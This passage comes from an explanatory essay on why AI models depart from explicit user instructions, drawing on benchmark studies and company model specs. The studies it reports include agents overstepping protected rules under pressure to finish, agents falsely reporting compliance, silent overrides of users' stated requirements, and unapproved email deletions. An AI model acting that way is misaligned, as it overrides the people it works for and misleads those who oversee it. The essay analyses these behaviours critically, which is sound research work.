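| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | factor of 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time the user had asked it to spend. It usually ran over when the requested time was shortest and stopped early when it was longest. The model almost completely replaced the requested time with its own default.

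The lack of a built-in clock explains some of these misses. On one hard question with a 75-second limit, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. But the missing clock can't explain the difference between models, because Astra doesn't have one either. The difference also remained when the researchers ran Fable in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's. Fable can also estimate elapsed time fairly well from its own record. When asked how long a finished run had taken, it was typically off by a factor of about 1.4.

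Fable also responded to the requested time much more on open-ended work, such as optimization, where there is always more to do. This suggests that it tended to stop when the task appeared complete. Stopping then often made little difference to its score, which was the same with the longest request as with the shortest on nearly two-thirds of tasks. In 14 of the 49 on-time agentic runs that the researchers examined, Astra appeared to finish the task and then slept until the time was up.

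### Short and recent rules that still fail

AgentTime nearly meets the conditions under which this view predicts that a model will follow a rule. The rule was short and came at the end of the prompt, and Astra's results show that an agent can follow it. By the end of a run of several hours, the rule would have been far back in the context, but Fable also missed most requests of a few minutes.

Restating a rule doesn't always restore compliance either. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ban on unapproved deletions in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The rule was then in the latest message, but the summary sometimes described the task as deleting promotional mail. Ding and colleagues had agents retry tasks they had partly failed, with the broken rules listed in the user's message. The share of fully compliant runs rose by 7 to 17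 percentage points across the four models tested, but the best model reached only 46%. Some of the remaining failures may have involved rules that weren't listed.

Models can also drop an instruction that is clearly visible in the prompt. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models a short prompt that assigned two opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time. When doing the task, they pointed it out 22% of the time, and in 45% of the replies they followed one role and dropped the other. No model could have satisfied both roles fully, so the study doesn't test ordinary rule-following, but it does show that a model can fail to mention an instruction it hasn't forgotten.

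Rules do still lose force, and this can combine with habit. In the earlier illustration, an instruction lowered the log-odds of a default by 5. Suppose the instruction's age or the number of other rules reduces that effect to 3. A default that starts at +1 then appears in 12% of runs instead of 2%, while one that starts at +4 appears in 73% instead of 27%. The same loss of force causes occasional lapses when the default is weak but makes the default the usual result when it is strong. If a rule agrees with the default, nobody will notice that the rule has lost force.

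This view does little to explain the queue script. The user gave four rules in one short message, the model replied at once, and the script would have done the timing and counting. If the model still writes growing waits, something else must be the cause.

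## Third view: models are trained and told to finish the task

Verifiable rewards usually depend on whether the result works, and seldom on how the model produced it. On this view, the model understands an explicit instruction and could follow it, but disregards it when following it would slow or prevent finishing the task, because training reinforced whatever behavior produced passing results. Prompts and harnesses add further instructions to keep going.

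If this view is right, a model should break a rule more often when following it would leave the task unfinished. Telling the model to finish should also increase violations, even when the rule's wording and position stay the same. Explanations based on habit or a long list of rules would not predict that.

### What a reward based on tests leaves out

Suppose a developer trains an agent to save a queue's messages to a file. The developer tells it to read the queue every 45 seconds and to stop after three empty readings in a row or after 20 minutes. After each run, a program checks only whether the file contains every message sent during the 20 minutes, and gives a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

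| What the agent does | Reward if all messages arrive at the start | Reward if one arrives after a five-minute gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps both rules | 1 | 0 |
| Uses growing waits of up to 60 seconds, but stops after three empty readings | 1 | 0 |
| Reads every 45 seconds, but ignores the three-reading rule | 1 | 1 |

In a common form of this training, the model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts that score above average become more likely. When all the messages arrive at the start, the three runs score the same, so training can't favor the one that kept the rules. When a message arrives late, only the run that ignored the stopping rule scores above zero. If a tenth of the training tasks include a late message, keeping that rule scores 0.9 on average and ignoring it scores 1. Training would then slightly favor ignoring the stopping rule and leave the model's habitual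 interval unchanged.

Published rewards can be almost this simple. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent whose test result was 1 if its repair passed every test and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the agent sometimes kept writing and revising tests until its run was cut off, although about 24% of the cut-off runs already contained a working repair. The developers therefore scaled down the reward for runs that ended without a submission:

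Reward = test result, if the agent submits its work

Reward = α × test result, if the agent runs out of time, steps or tokens

Neither line has a term for instructions about how to work. The second line also means that an agent trained this way learns to finish, which is different from learning never to stop.

Some developers do score how a model carries out a task. The reward in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) penalizes inefficient or "non-standard" behavior, whatever the outcome. But this penalty doesn't reward a model for following a user's unusual request, and it could discourage the model from doing so.

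*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reward based on tests could miss. It contains 303 repair tasks, each with one set of tests for the bug and another for a requirement based on reviewers' comments in real projects. For example, one task required an error message to name the unsupported data type. Every task has a known solution that passes both sets. Four models, all told about the requirements, produced 644 repairs that fixed the bug, but 221 (34%) broke the requirement. A reward based only on the bug's tests would have given all 644 full marks.

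When the researchers withheld the requirement, GPT-5.5 still met it in 54.6% of its working repairs, compared with 70.5% when the requirement was stated. Stating it therefore prevented only about a third of GPT-5.5's violations. It also lowered all four models' bug-fix rates, by 0.7 to 9.9 percentage points. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the smaller drops may be due to chance. If the effect is real, though, a reward that counts only fixed bugs would slightly favor a model that gave the requirement less weight. This may be one reason constraint violations make up a rising share of developers' complaints.

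### Why stopping conditions are most exposed

A stopping condition tells a model to do less work than it could. An agent that stops after phase 1 as instructed leaves phases 2 and 3 undone, and a test of the whole project would count that as a failure. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software jobs, Claude Opus 4.7 neared the end of its budget and submitted a compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests. The benchmark scored the run zero and classified it as "premature termination". If a user had asked the agent to stop once 99% of the tests passed, the same run would have been correct.

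Developers' prompting guidance also encourages models to finish the task. One sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes the instruction to "persist until you've completed the task the user asked for". Another lists when the model should stop: a significant change in scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision the user has to make, and any irreversible or destructive action. A user's request to pause after each phase isn't on the list, although the prompt limits the model to authorized steps within the task's scope.

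According to the same guide, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The advice therefore partly corrects for a model that sometimes stops sooner than developers want, which counts against the idea that training always produces agents that won't stop. Claude Fable 5.1's early stops in AgentTime also suggest a tendency to finish rather than keep working.

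*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of a rule like "stop after three empty readings". Agents answered questions using a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. Without a stopping rule, they nearly always recognized the useless results but mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped to answer on only 1 of 292 questions. The smaller models would have been right 15% to 17% of the time if they had answered at that point, but searching further led them to a right answer at most 7% of the time.

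The researchers then wrote the rule into the prompt, telling agents to answer after five consecutive useless results. Two of the four open models partly followed it, and the other two answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. A tendency to keep working can't explain those early answers. These models seem to have had trouble basing an action on a running count, which is closer to the previous view.

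Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, attribute such persistence to models being trained to complete tasks. They took solvable software repairs and blocked some in ways that only outside help could fix, for example by making the source files read-only. Agents found enough evidence of the block in 98.6% of those runs, but in 33.5% they still used up their entire budget of 80 steps. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for when to use it, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

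The agents in this study had no explicit stopping rule to break. Much of their persistence disappeared once the instructions presented a handoff as an acceptable ending, so it was not a fixed drive to finish. The study also doesn't compare models before and after training, so its explanation for the persistence is untested.

### Unfinished-Bench

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether pressure to finish makes agents break rules. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven fictional organizations, including a payments company, a regional health system and a university. In each scenario, a user assigns an ordinary task and leaves. The agent can't finish the task without changing something that a rule protects, such as a payment that still lacks an approval. It can follow the rule by doing part of the task, then stopping and reporting back. A program detects violations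 by checking whether the protected item changed.

The same rule appeared either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's own instruction. A third version of each scenario had no rule. The researchers ran the versions with a rule both with and without "persistence", which had three parts:

- The harness kept its standard instructions to work until the task is complete.
- The user's message ended with a sentence telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished.
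- Whenever the agent stopped short of the goal, the harness told it to continue, up to six times.

Twelve open models completed 13,968 runs, of which 9,312 belong to the main comparison and the rest are controls.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The instruction to finish seems to have caused the increase. In a control condition, the harness sent a notice whenever the agent stopped, but the notice didn't include an instruction to continue. The frequency of violations then differed significantly from that in the runs without persistence in only 1 of 24 comparisons. In the main experiment, half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before the harness had sent any reminder, when the agent had received only the opening instructions.

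In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had also appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used one of the tools for the job. A judge model reviewed a sample of the runs that broke a rule only with persistence and found that the most common justification was the user's goal, given in 83% of them. A stated reason may not be the cause, but this one is what we would expect if pressure to finish were responsible.

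In 60 of the 178 violations in that sample, the agent falsely said in its final report that it had complied. In 67, it disclosed the violation, sometimes with a justification. In most of the others, it described the action without calling it a violation.

Persistence mattered much less than where the rule appeared. On the log-odds scale used earlier, persistence raised violations by about 0.5 for document rules and 0.6 for user-stated ones, while moving the rule from the user's instruction to a document raised them by more than 2. These figures are rough because the averages combine very different models, but the difference is large. When the user stated the rule, models kept it in 91.5% of runs, even though they were under pressure to finish and keeping the rule meant leaving the task incomplete.

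In Harness-IF's main test, agents broke rules in user messages most often, but the rules differed between locations. Unfinished-Bench moved the same rule between locations, so it is better evidence about the effect of location. Putting the rule in a document may also have given agents a reason to side with the user, who had asked for the whole job and never mentioned the rule. The queue user states the rules personally, so the lower violation rates are more relevant.

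The models also differed widely. Without persistence, six of them broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b's rate rose from 64.9% to 89.7%, while GLM 5.3's rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. GLM 5.3 took the same action in 94.3% of runs when no rule forbade it, so its low rate wasn't simply due to reluctance to act. A capable agent can therefore finish permitted work and still obey a rule that forbids an action.

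Unfinished-Bench tested no commercial models. A smaller study by the same team, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), included one, GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna broke a documented rule in 13 of 48 runs with the added persistence and in none of 48 without it. Eleven of those 13 runs were on one of the study's three tasks, so the result may not apply widely. Across all four models in the study, the violation rate rose from 29.2% to 58.3% with the added persistence.

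The same prompts also raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9% on a set of hard optimization problems, which helps explain why developers use them. Both studies used prompts and the harness to make models more persistent, so they support the claim that models break rules because they are told to finish, but they don't show that training has the same effect.

### Whether coding agents follow a plan

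A plan consists of rules about how to work, so a reward for results alone gives a model little reason to follow one. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs under eight planning conditions. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Other conditions removed, added or reordered phases, repeated the plan during the run, or gave no plan at all. The researchers scored each run as follows:

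Compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share of phases that it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code and patches it but skips both testing phases scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall. An agent can therefore get a respectable score despite skipping half the plan.

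Three of the four models tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. GPT-5 mini often skipped it on easier problems but followed the plan more closely on harder ones, as one would expect if it did only what finishing required. The test could also keep a model from fixing the bug. For each model, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently solved only without a plan. In the cases the researchers examined, the model with the plan had written a faulty test and then got stuck trying to satisfy it. A reward for working repairs would favor skipping the test in those cases.

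Overall, though, skipping phases didn't help the agents finish. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the standard plan significantly more closely than unsuccessful ones. In a comparison based on only 31 bugs, compliance also fell by an average of 13% on a harder benchmark, where the DeepSeek models often kept searching and patching without reaching validation.

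Habit explains some of the departures better. Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through the four standard phases, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it. When the plan moved the reproducing test to after the patch, Devstral-small often wrote it first anyway. Its average order score on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, which is what an agent would get by always keeping to the usual order. The reordered plan contained the same phases, so keeping the usual order saved no work. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents prefer the order that works better for them, and Devstral-small did fix somewhat fewer bugs under the reordered plan.

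### Drift toward security and privacy

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that agents drifted away from the quicker option, the opposite of what we would expect if a drive to finish were the main cause. They gave three models 12 coding steps and a context file with a constraint that favored one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In some conditions, they added code comments with arguments against the constraint. They ran each model ten times per condition.

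In one condition, the context file told the agents to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while comments in the code argued for checking again. GPT-5 mini added the extra check increasingly often, and by the ninth step it broke the constraint in every run. When the researchers reversed both the constraint and the comments, it drifted little toward skipping the check. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned a constraint against anonymizing user data when comments appealed to privacy, but they almost never dropped a constraint that required anonymizing it.

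The agents could have completed each step either way, so a drive to finish doesn't explain why they chose security or privacy. Values learned in training are a better explanation, but there were exceptions. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept the rule about login checks, and Grok sometimes gave up privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

The projects were small, the constraints were somewhat artificial, and every comparison involved security or privacy. Some comments were also written as if they carried legal or managerial authority, so an agent that followed them may have been deciding whom to obey.

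### Substitutions that don't help to finish

In Unfinished-Bench, the agent can't complete the task without breaking the rule. The queue user's rules don't prevent the agent from completing the task, and the fixed wait even takes less code.

Saving effort explains little about the faulty script. An agent that watches the queue itself would finish sooner by stopping at the first empty reading, but a model that only writes the script is done once it has written it, whichever stopping condition it uses. Lengthening the waits between readings would save the agent only two readings in 20 minutes, and logging every check adds work.

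Habit could explain all three changes, and a reward based on tests would not correct it. In the earlier table, the agent with growing waits earned the same reward as the one that kept both rules. If a model already wrote growing waits in most of its attempts, and those attempts passed, nothing in the reward would make them rarer.

Graders' preferences could also be responsible, if reviewers or judge models tend to favor scripts with growing waits. The penalties in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* show that some training discourages unusual ways of working, though they concern general engineering practice rather than the wait intervals users specify. Camassa and Shiller's comparison of OLMo versions gives some evidence against this explanation, because preference training helped the model keep to an instruction more than any other stage did. But their tests used instructions that didn't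 conflict with any professional convention graders might prefer.

To separate these explanations, a developer could save a copy of a model after each stage of training and give each copy the queue request with and without the 45-second rule. If growing waits were already common without the rule after the first stage, that would suggest the habit came from the training text. If they became common during preference training, graders' taste would be the more likely cause. If the default stayed the same but violations of the rule rose during training on test results, that would be evidence that training for completion weakens rule-following. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.

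## Fourth view: a good assistant should sometimes depart from the letter

The explanations so far treat a broken rule as a failure, but people who hold this fourth view would first ask whether the rule was what the user wanted. Users mistype numbers, overlook cases and copy settings from old projects, so an instruction is strong but not conclusive evidence of what they want. If a user asked for a queue reading every 45 milliseconds for 20 minutes, a script that followed the instruction literally would make nearly 27,000 requests. Most users would be glad if the model treated "milliseconds" as a likely mistake for "seconds".

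This view is mainly about how models should behave, but it also suggests why they depart from instructions. A model that replaces 45-second waits with increasingly long ones might be exercising judgment, even if it does so badly. But even if models should sometimes depart from their instructions, judgment may not be the reason they do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's own choices, and act with care. The first is the foundation, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Instructions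 are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but they still need interpreting. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the previous one, a model following an instruction has to understand who is trying to achieve what, not just read the words literally.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, sums up the change as asking the model to grasp what people want rather than follow instructions word for word. OpenAI's own explanation is narrower than this summary, which could sound like permission to override a clear rule. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the purpose as good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". That includes what the queue script should do if the connection drops, but not how long it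 should wait between readings, because the user gave a number for that.

The Spec also warns against too much interpretation. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that although a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that people did not fully anticipate, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of the user's. The model may raise considerations the user has missed, such as the chance of regretting an angry email. But it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

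In one of the Spec's examples, described by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Placing the order without comment ignores the earlier request, and flatly refusing gives it too much weight. In the recommended reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding. It asks even though it has real evidence of a conflict, since both requests came from the user.

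Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about hard cases. That criticism seems fair for a rule like the 45-second wait. Nothing else the user said conflicts with the instruction, and the only argument against it is general engineering practice. The lava cake example doesn't show how much weight to give that practice.

Anthropic's guidance comes closer to settling the question. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company asks the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way.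 By the same reasoning, a model could recommend growing waits, but it should write the 45-second version.

### Why a stated rule outranks a default

The Spec ranks instructions by authority. The highest are rules that nothing in a conversation can override, followed by rules that OpenAI sets for particular products or age groups, rules that developers can change, rules that a user can lift by explicit instruction, and guidelines that context can implicitly override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes defaults as the model's "best guess" at what to do when the user or developer has not specified a preference. Such a guess has no authority once the user has stated a preference, so under OpenAI's own framework, a model told "every 45 seconds" should write that interval instead of its habitual growing waits.

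Two of the arguments in that article apply to departures in general. One is that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the result, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The queue user may be comparing evenly spaced readings, or may have agreed on the interval with whoever runs the server, and the request wouldn't mention either fact. The other is that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be using its power to settle moral questions for everyone who uses the models. That concern hardly applies to a polling interval, but it explains why the company wouldn't want models to habitually override people for their own good.

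The article also considers whether an advanced model could work out the right behavior from a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but argues that it can't determine which trade-offs a person should prefer. Choosing between a steady interval and a lighter load on the server is a small example. A more capable model could calculate the load more precisely, but the calculation wouldn't show which of the two the user cares about more.

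OpenAI's position has changed more in emphasis than in substance. The August 2026 version of the Spec opened its rules with the chain of command, the system that ranks instructions. The October version places the chain of command under faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged and the document similar in philosophy and practice. The March article already said models should respect both the "letter and spirit" of instructions with higher authority.

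A few October changes do affect when a model may depart from the letter of an instruction. The model needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request implies, and it should point out trade-offs between cost, speed and quality where necessary. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. In the queue case, these rules would prevent a model from treating "the user wouldn't want to overload the server" as something the user had said.

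The new version leaves the model almost no room for judgment about orders to stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model must cooperate when people with the proper authority tell it to pause or abandon a task. The stated reason is that the model's judgment may be wrong even when it is confident. This principle is meant to protect human oversight of AI, so it doesn't cover every stopping condition in a user's request, such as one in a polling script. But the reason applies more widely, because an agent that continues past a stopping point has usually judged that continuing is useful.

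All of this describes how the two companies want their models to behave. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI says this is because training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that the model behaves differently in a new situation. A model that learns from examples to look past careless wording could therefore look past careful wording too.

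### Code models that followed wrong instructions

The case for departing from an instruction is strongest when the model has evidence that the instruction is wrong. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) created such cases with 538 faulty Python programs. Five models tried to repair each program under three conditions: with a person's correct diagnosis of the bug, with a confident but wrong diagnosis that blamed another part of the code, and with no diagnosis. Every program came with tests, so the researchers could check whether each repair worked.

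All five models did best with the correct diagnosis, and their performance dropped most with the wrong one. The three open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, repaired fewer programs with a wrong diagnosis than with none. The wrong diagnoses hurt GPT-5.3 Codex least and GLM-5 most.

The researchers also showed the models the wrong diagnoses separately and asked only whether each one identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered no. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that models recognize a wrong instruction and follow it anyway, which they call "blind obedience".

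That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The recognition test used only wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have got a perfect score. Some repairs would also have failed whatever the instruction, since the models failed on some programs even without a diagnosis. Comparing results with a wrong diagnosis to results with none avoids both problems, and in that comparison the open-weight models clearly did worse because they followed the wrong diagnosis.

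In a further experiment, the researchers took the programs that this process had left failing more tests than at the start. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-5.1 Codex read the code but not the test results and gave a new wrong diagnosis. The model doing the repairs could see a failing test each time, yet it did not become more likely to depart from the advice as the rounds went on. It then had five more rounds to repair the program without any advice. Most programs never passed more tests than the original faulty version had.

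The models did much better working alone from the original faulty programs, solving most of the recoverable ones within two rounds. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the difference to the damage done by obeying. But one experiment used programs that a model had failed to fix unaided, while the other used programs that a wrong diagnosis had made worse, and these may have been harder to repair in the first place.

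Even with these reservations, the study shows that literal obedience has a downside. The user in these tests wanted a working program, and the diagnosis was only a means to that end. The best response would have been to repair the real fault and explain that the diagnosis looked mistaken. A 45-second interval is different because it is part of what the user wants, not a claim about the code that a test could prove false.

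The results also fit poorly with the idea that good judgment explains substitutions. A model with good judgment should be most willing to depart from an instruction when it is demonstrably wrong and following it would break the program. In this study, models often followed such instructions, while in Harness-IF and the other studies of explicit rules, models broke rules that were harmless to follow. This is the opposite of what good judgment would produce, though the contrast is only suggestive because the studies used different models and tasks.

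### Departures that the user never hears about

A user can correct a bad departure only after learning about it. If the reply to the queue request mentions that the script uses growing waits, the user can change them in a minute. Otherwise, the user may rely on unevenly spaced readings for weeks. Disclosure makes the model's decision more like a proposal, so defenders of flexible interpretation have as much reason to insist on it as anyone else.

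Disclosure comes in degrees. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that alter the claims in a document they are working from, and sorts these changes partly by how visible they are to the reader. Some are fully visible, some are partly visible, and what the paper calls "silent inversion" is invisible. In one example, a document stated that nuclear energy is essential for addressing climate change. GPT-4o's version attributed this claim to a "purportedly large-scale collaboration" and added that the document gave no specific data. The prompt included wording meant to prevent such changes.

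The remark about missing data may well be fair, but someone who read only GPT-4o's version would assume that the doubtful tone came from the original. Code can raise the same problem, for example when a reply says that the script "polls the queue with sensible backoff". The description is accurate, and a careful reader could infer from it that the waits grow, but the user wouldn't learn that the model had dropped the interval they requested. A proper disclosure includes the instruction, the change and the reason.

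Models seem to vary widely in how often they leave out such information. In a December 2026 study of 145 business prompts and 15 models, AlShikh counted silent overrides in 42.8% of prompts for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The pooled rate for the other 13 models was 5.8%. That is about 62 overrides for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Fable 5.2, compared with eight or nine for a model at the pooled rate, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

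The cause of the gap is much less certain. Rates like these depend heavily on what a study counts as an override, and they don't show how many of the changes users would have accepted if the model had told them. They also don't show that the models reverted to their defaults, because testing that would require running the models without the instruction. Still, if habits learned from public text and code fully explained the gap, models from different developers would probably be more alike. Another plausible explanation is that developers train their models to interpret requests differently.

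OpenAI reported a related problem when it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. In two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Such an omission leaves the user as misinformed as a substitution does, though it isn't a substitution itself, because the model may have had no way to do what the user asked. OpenAI also reported that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so at least some of them are easy to prevent.

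Other evidence suggests that models can disclose conflicts when they are set up to do so. In Xu and Wu's experiments, Claude Code nearly always told the user when the context file conflicted with the existing code, while Codex CLI almost never did. A model that departs from an instruction can therefore tell the user. But agents sometimes claim to have followed instructions when they haven't, as developers found in real coding sessions, so a user can't assume that a model kept every rule just because it gave no warning.

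### When a departure is defensible

The decision depends on how likely the instruction is to be a mistake and on the cost of each kind of error. Let q be the probability that the instruction doesn't express what the user wants. Let F be the cost of following a mistaken instruction, and D the cost of silently changing a correct one. If the model's replacement is always right when the instruction is wrong, then:

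Expected cost of following = q × F

Expected cost of a silent change = (1 − q) × D

A silent change therefore has the lower expected cost only when:

q > D ÷ (D + F)

If wrongly changing an instruction is as bad as wrongly following one, the model needs to be more than 50% sure that the instruction is a mistake before changing it. If wrongly changing one is three times as bad, the model needs to be more than 75% sure.

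The real threshold is higher, because the replacement may be wrong too. A user who typed 45 by mistake may have meant 4 or 5 seconds, so a likely typo is not evidence that the user wanted waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds.

The model can also make the change and tell the user, or ask before doing anything. The table compares the four options for two versions of the queue request by the minutes of the user's time they take, with all inputs invented. Asking takes 1 minute and always produces the right answer. Reading a note about a change takes 0.1 minutes, and reversing an unwanted change after reading the note takes 2. Discovering and repairing an unwanted silent change takes 30. Following a mistaken instruction wastes 10 minutes for the 45-second interval and 60 for the 45-millisecond one, since the shorter interval might run up a bill or overload the server.

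| | "Every 45 seconds" | "Every 45 milliseconds" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the instruction is a mistake | 2% | 95% |
| Expected cost of following it | 0.2 | 57 |
| Expected cost of a silent change | 29.4 | 1.5 |
| Expected cost of a change with a note | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Cost of asking first | 1 | 1 |

For the 45-second interval, following the instruction causes users the least trouble by far. Even asking first would waste more of their time than it saved. Among 1,000 users making this request, a model that always changed the interval would help at most 20 and give at least 980 an interval they hadn't asked for.

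For the 45-millisecond interval, changing the number and adding a note is the best option, with asking not far behind. Changing it silently is also much better than obeying blindly. In both columns, a change with a note beats a silent change, and the note takes almost no effort to write. This advantage holds for almost any realistic inputs, as long as the user reads the note in time to act on it.

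That condition fails when the action is hard to undo. A script is harmless until somebody runs it, so the user has a chance to read the note first. An agent that deletes emails and then explains why has told the user too late, so the instruction that Summer Yue's agent wait for approval was worth following to the letter. If an agent can't reach the user and is unsure about an irreversible step, it should skip the step and report that it did so. For the milliseconds request, an agent working overnight could read the queue every 45 seconds and explain why at the top of its report.

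### Applying this to the queue script

The calculation depends on the model's estimate of q, which is likely to be biased by the model's own habits. A model that nearly always writes growing waits may mistake a fixed wait for an oversight. But a rule that goes against custom is often more likely to be deliberate, because people who would be happy with the usual approach have little reason to specify something else. The queue user also gave three other exact requirements, which suggests they had thought about the details. Some users copy numbers from old scripts without thinking, but even then a steady 45-second wait does no damage.

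Changing the interval would also help very little, since growing waits would save only two readings. If load were a concern, the model could keep the interval and mention the option of adding a small random offset, though even that is hardly necessary for one script.

If the user had mentioned that the server accepts at most one request per minute, the 45-second interval would conflict with that limit, and the model would have good reason to use 60 seconds and explain why. Published advice about retrying failed calls is much weaker evidence that the interval should change.

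The change to the stopping condition is harder to defend, because it saves at most 90 seconds of watching and can end the job before the first message arrives. The change to logging is the easiest of the three to defend, because a user who later needs to find a fault may regret having so few lines. But the model could still print only when the count changes, as instructed, and offer to add a log file.

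None of the three changes in the example is a defensible departure, and they are unlikely to have come from judgment, because the model didn't explain them. If it had weighed the user's interests and decided against the 45-second interval, it would have had a reason that it could have given in one sentence. Perhaps a model could make a considered choice and then fail to report it, as the GPT-6.2 models sometimes failed to report obstacles. But habit is a simpler explanation for both the change and the failure to explain it, since a model that writes a familiar script out of habit has made no decision to report.

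To help separate the two, a tester could give the same model the 45-second rule in two settings, once with the queue on a shared server close to its limit and once with it on the user's own, otherwise idle laptop. If the model is exercising judgment, it should write growing waits more often for the shared server and usually give the reason. If it writes them equally often in both settings and gives no reason, concern for the server isn't causing the change.

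## Whether models register the rule they break, and whether reasoning helps

If a model writes increasingly long waits because the 45-second rule no longer influences it, its reasoning should contain little trace of the rule. Some trace should remain if a habit outweighed the rule or the model decided against it. For example, a reasoning model might note the 45 seconds and then write its usual loop anyway, which would suggest habit.

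If a model mentions a rule, the rule was still available to it at that point. Not mentioning the rule is weaker evidence that the model had lost it, because a model can use a number without first writing it down. In Unfinished-Bench, the rule was nearly always in the agent's context before the agent broke it, but this shows only that the agent had received the text. Researchers have looked for better evidence in models' written reasoning and internal computations.

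### Puzzles with one altered condition

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a test of 164 problems that resemble well-known ones but contain a condition that changes the answer. Of these, 34 come from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 50 from the MATH500 collection, and 80 from ten classic puzzles. For the mathematics problems, a language model proposed five unusual conditions for each of 220 originals. A second model discarded variants that were contradictory or unsolvable, or that had the same answer as the original, and a person with mathematical expertise checked the rest.

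In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a breeding pair produces a growing population. One puzzle changes the problem by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number stays the same. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, assumed the rabbits were temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

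To separate such cases from plain misreading, the researchers had a judge model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and decide whether they reflected the altered condition. Their main measure counts only the runs that passed this check:

Accuracy when understood = (runs that understood the condition and got the right answer) ÷ (runs that understood the condition)

On the AIME items, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 59.1% and its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B, scored 49.2%. Their error ranges overlap (roughly 51% to 67% and 42% to 56%), so this pair alone is weak evidence that reasoning hurts. The table also shows other pairs and the share of all runs that were right, whether or not the model had understood the condition.

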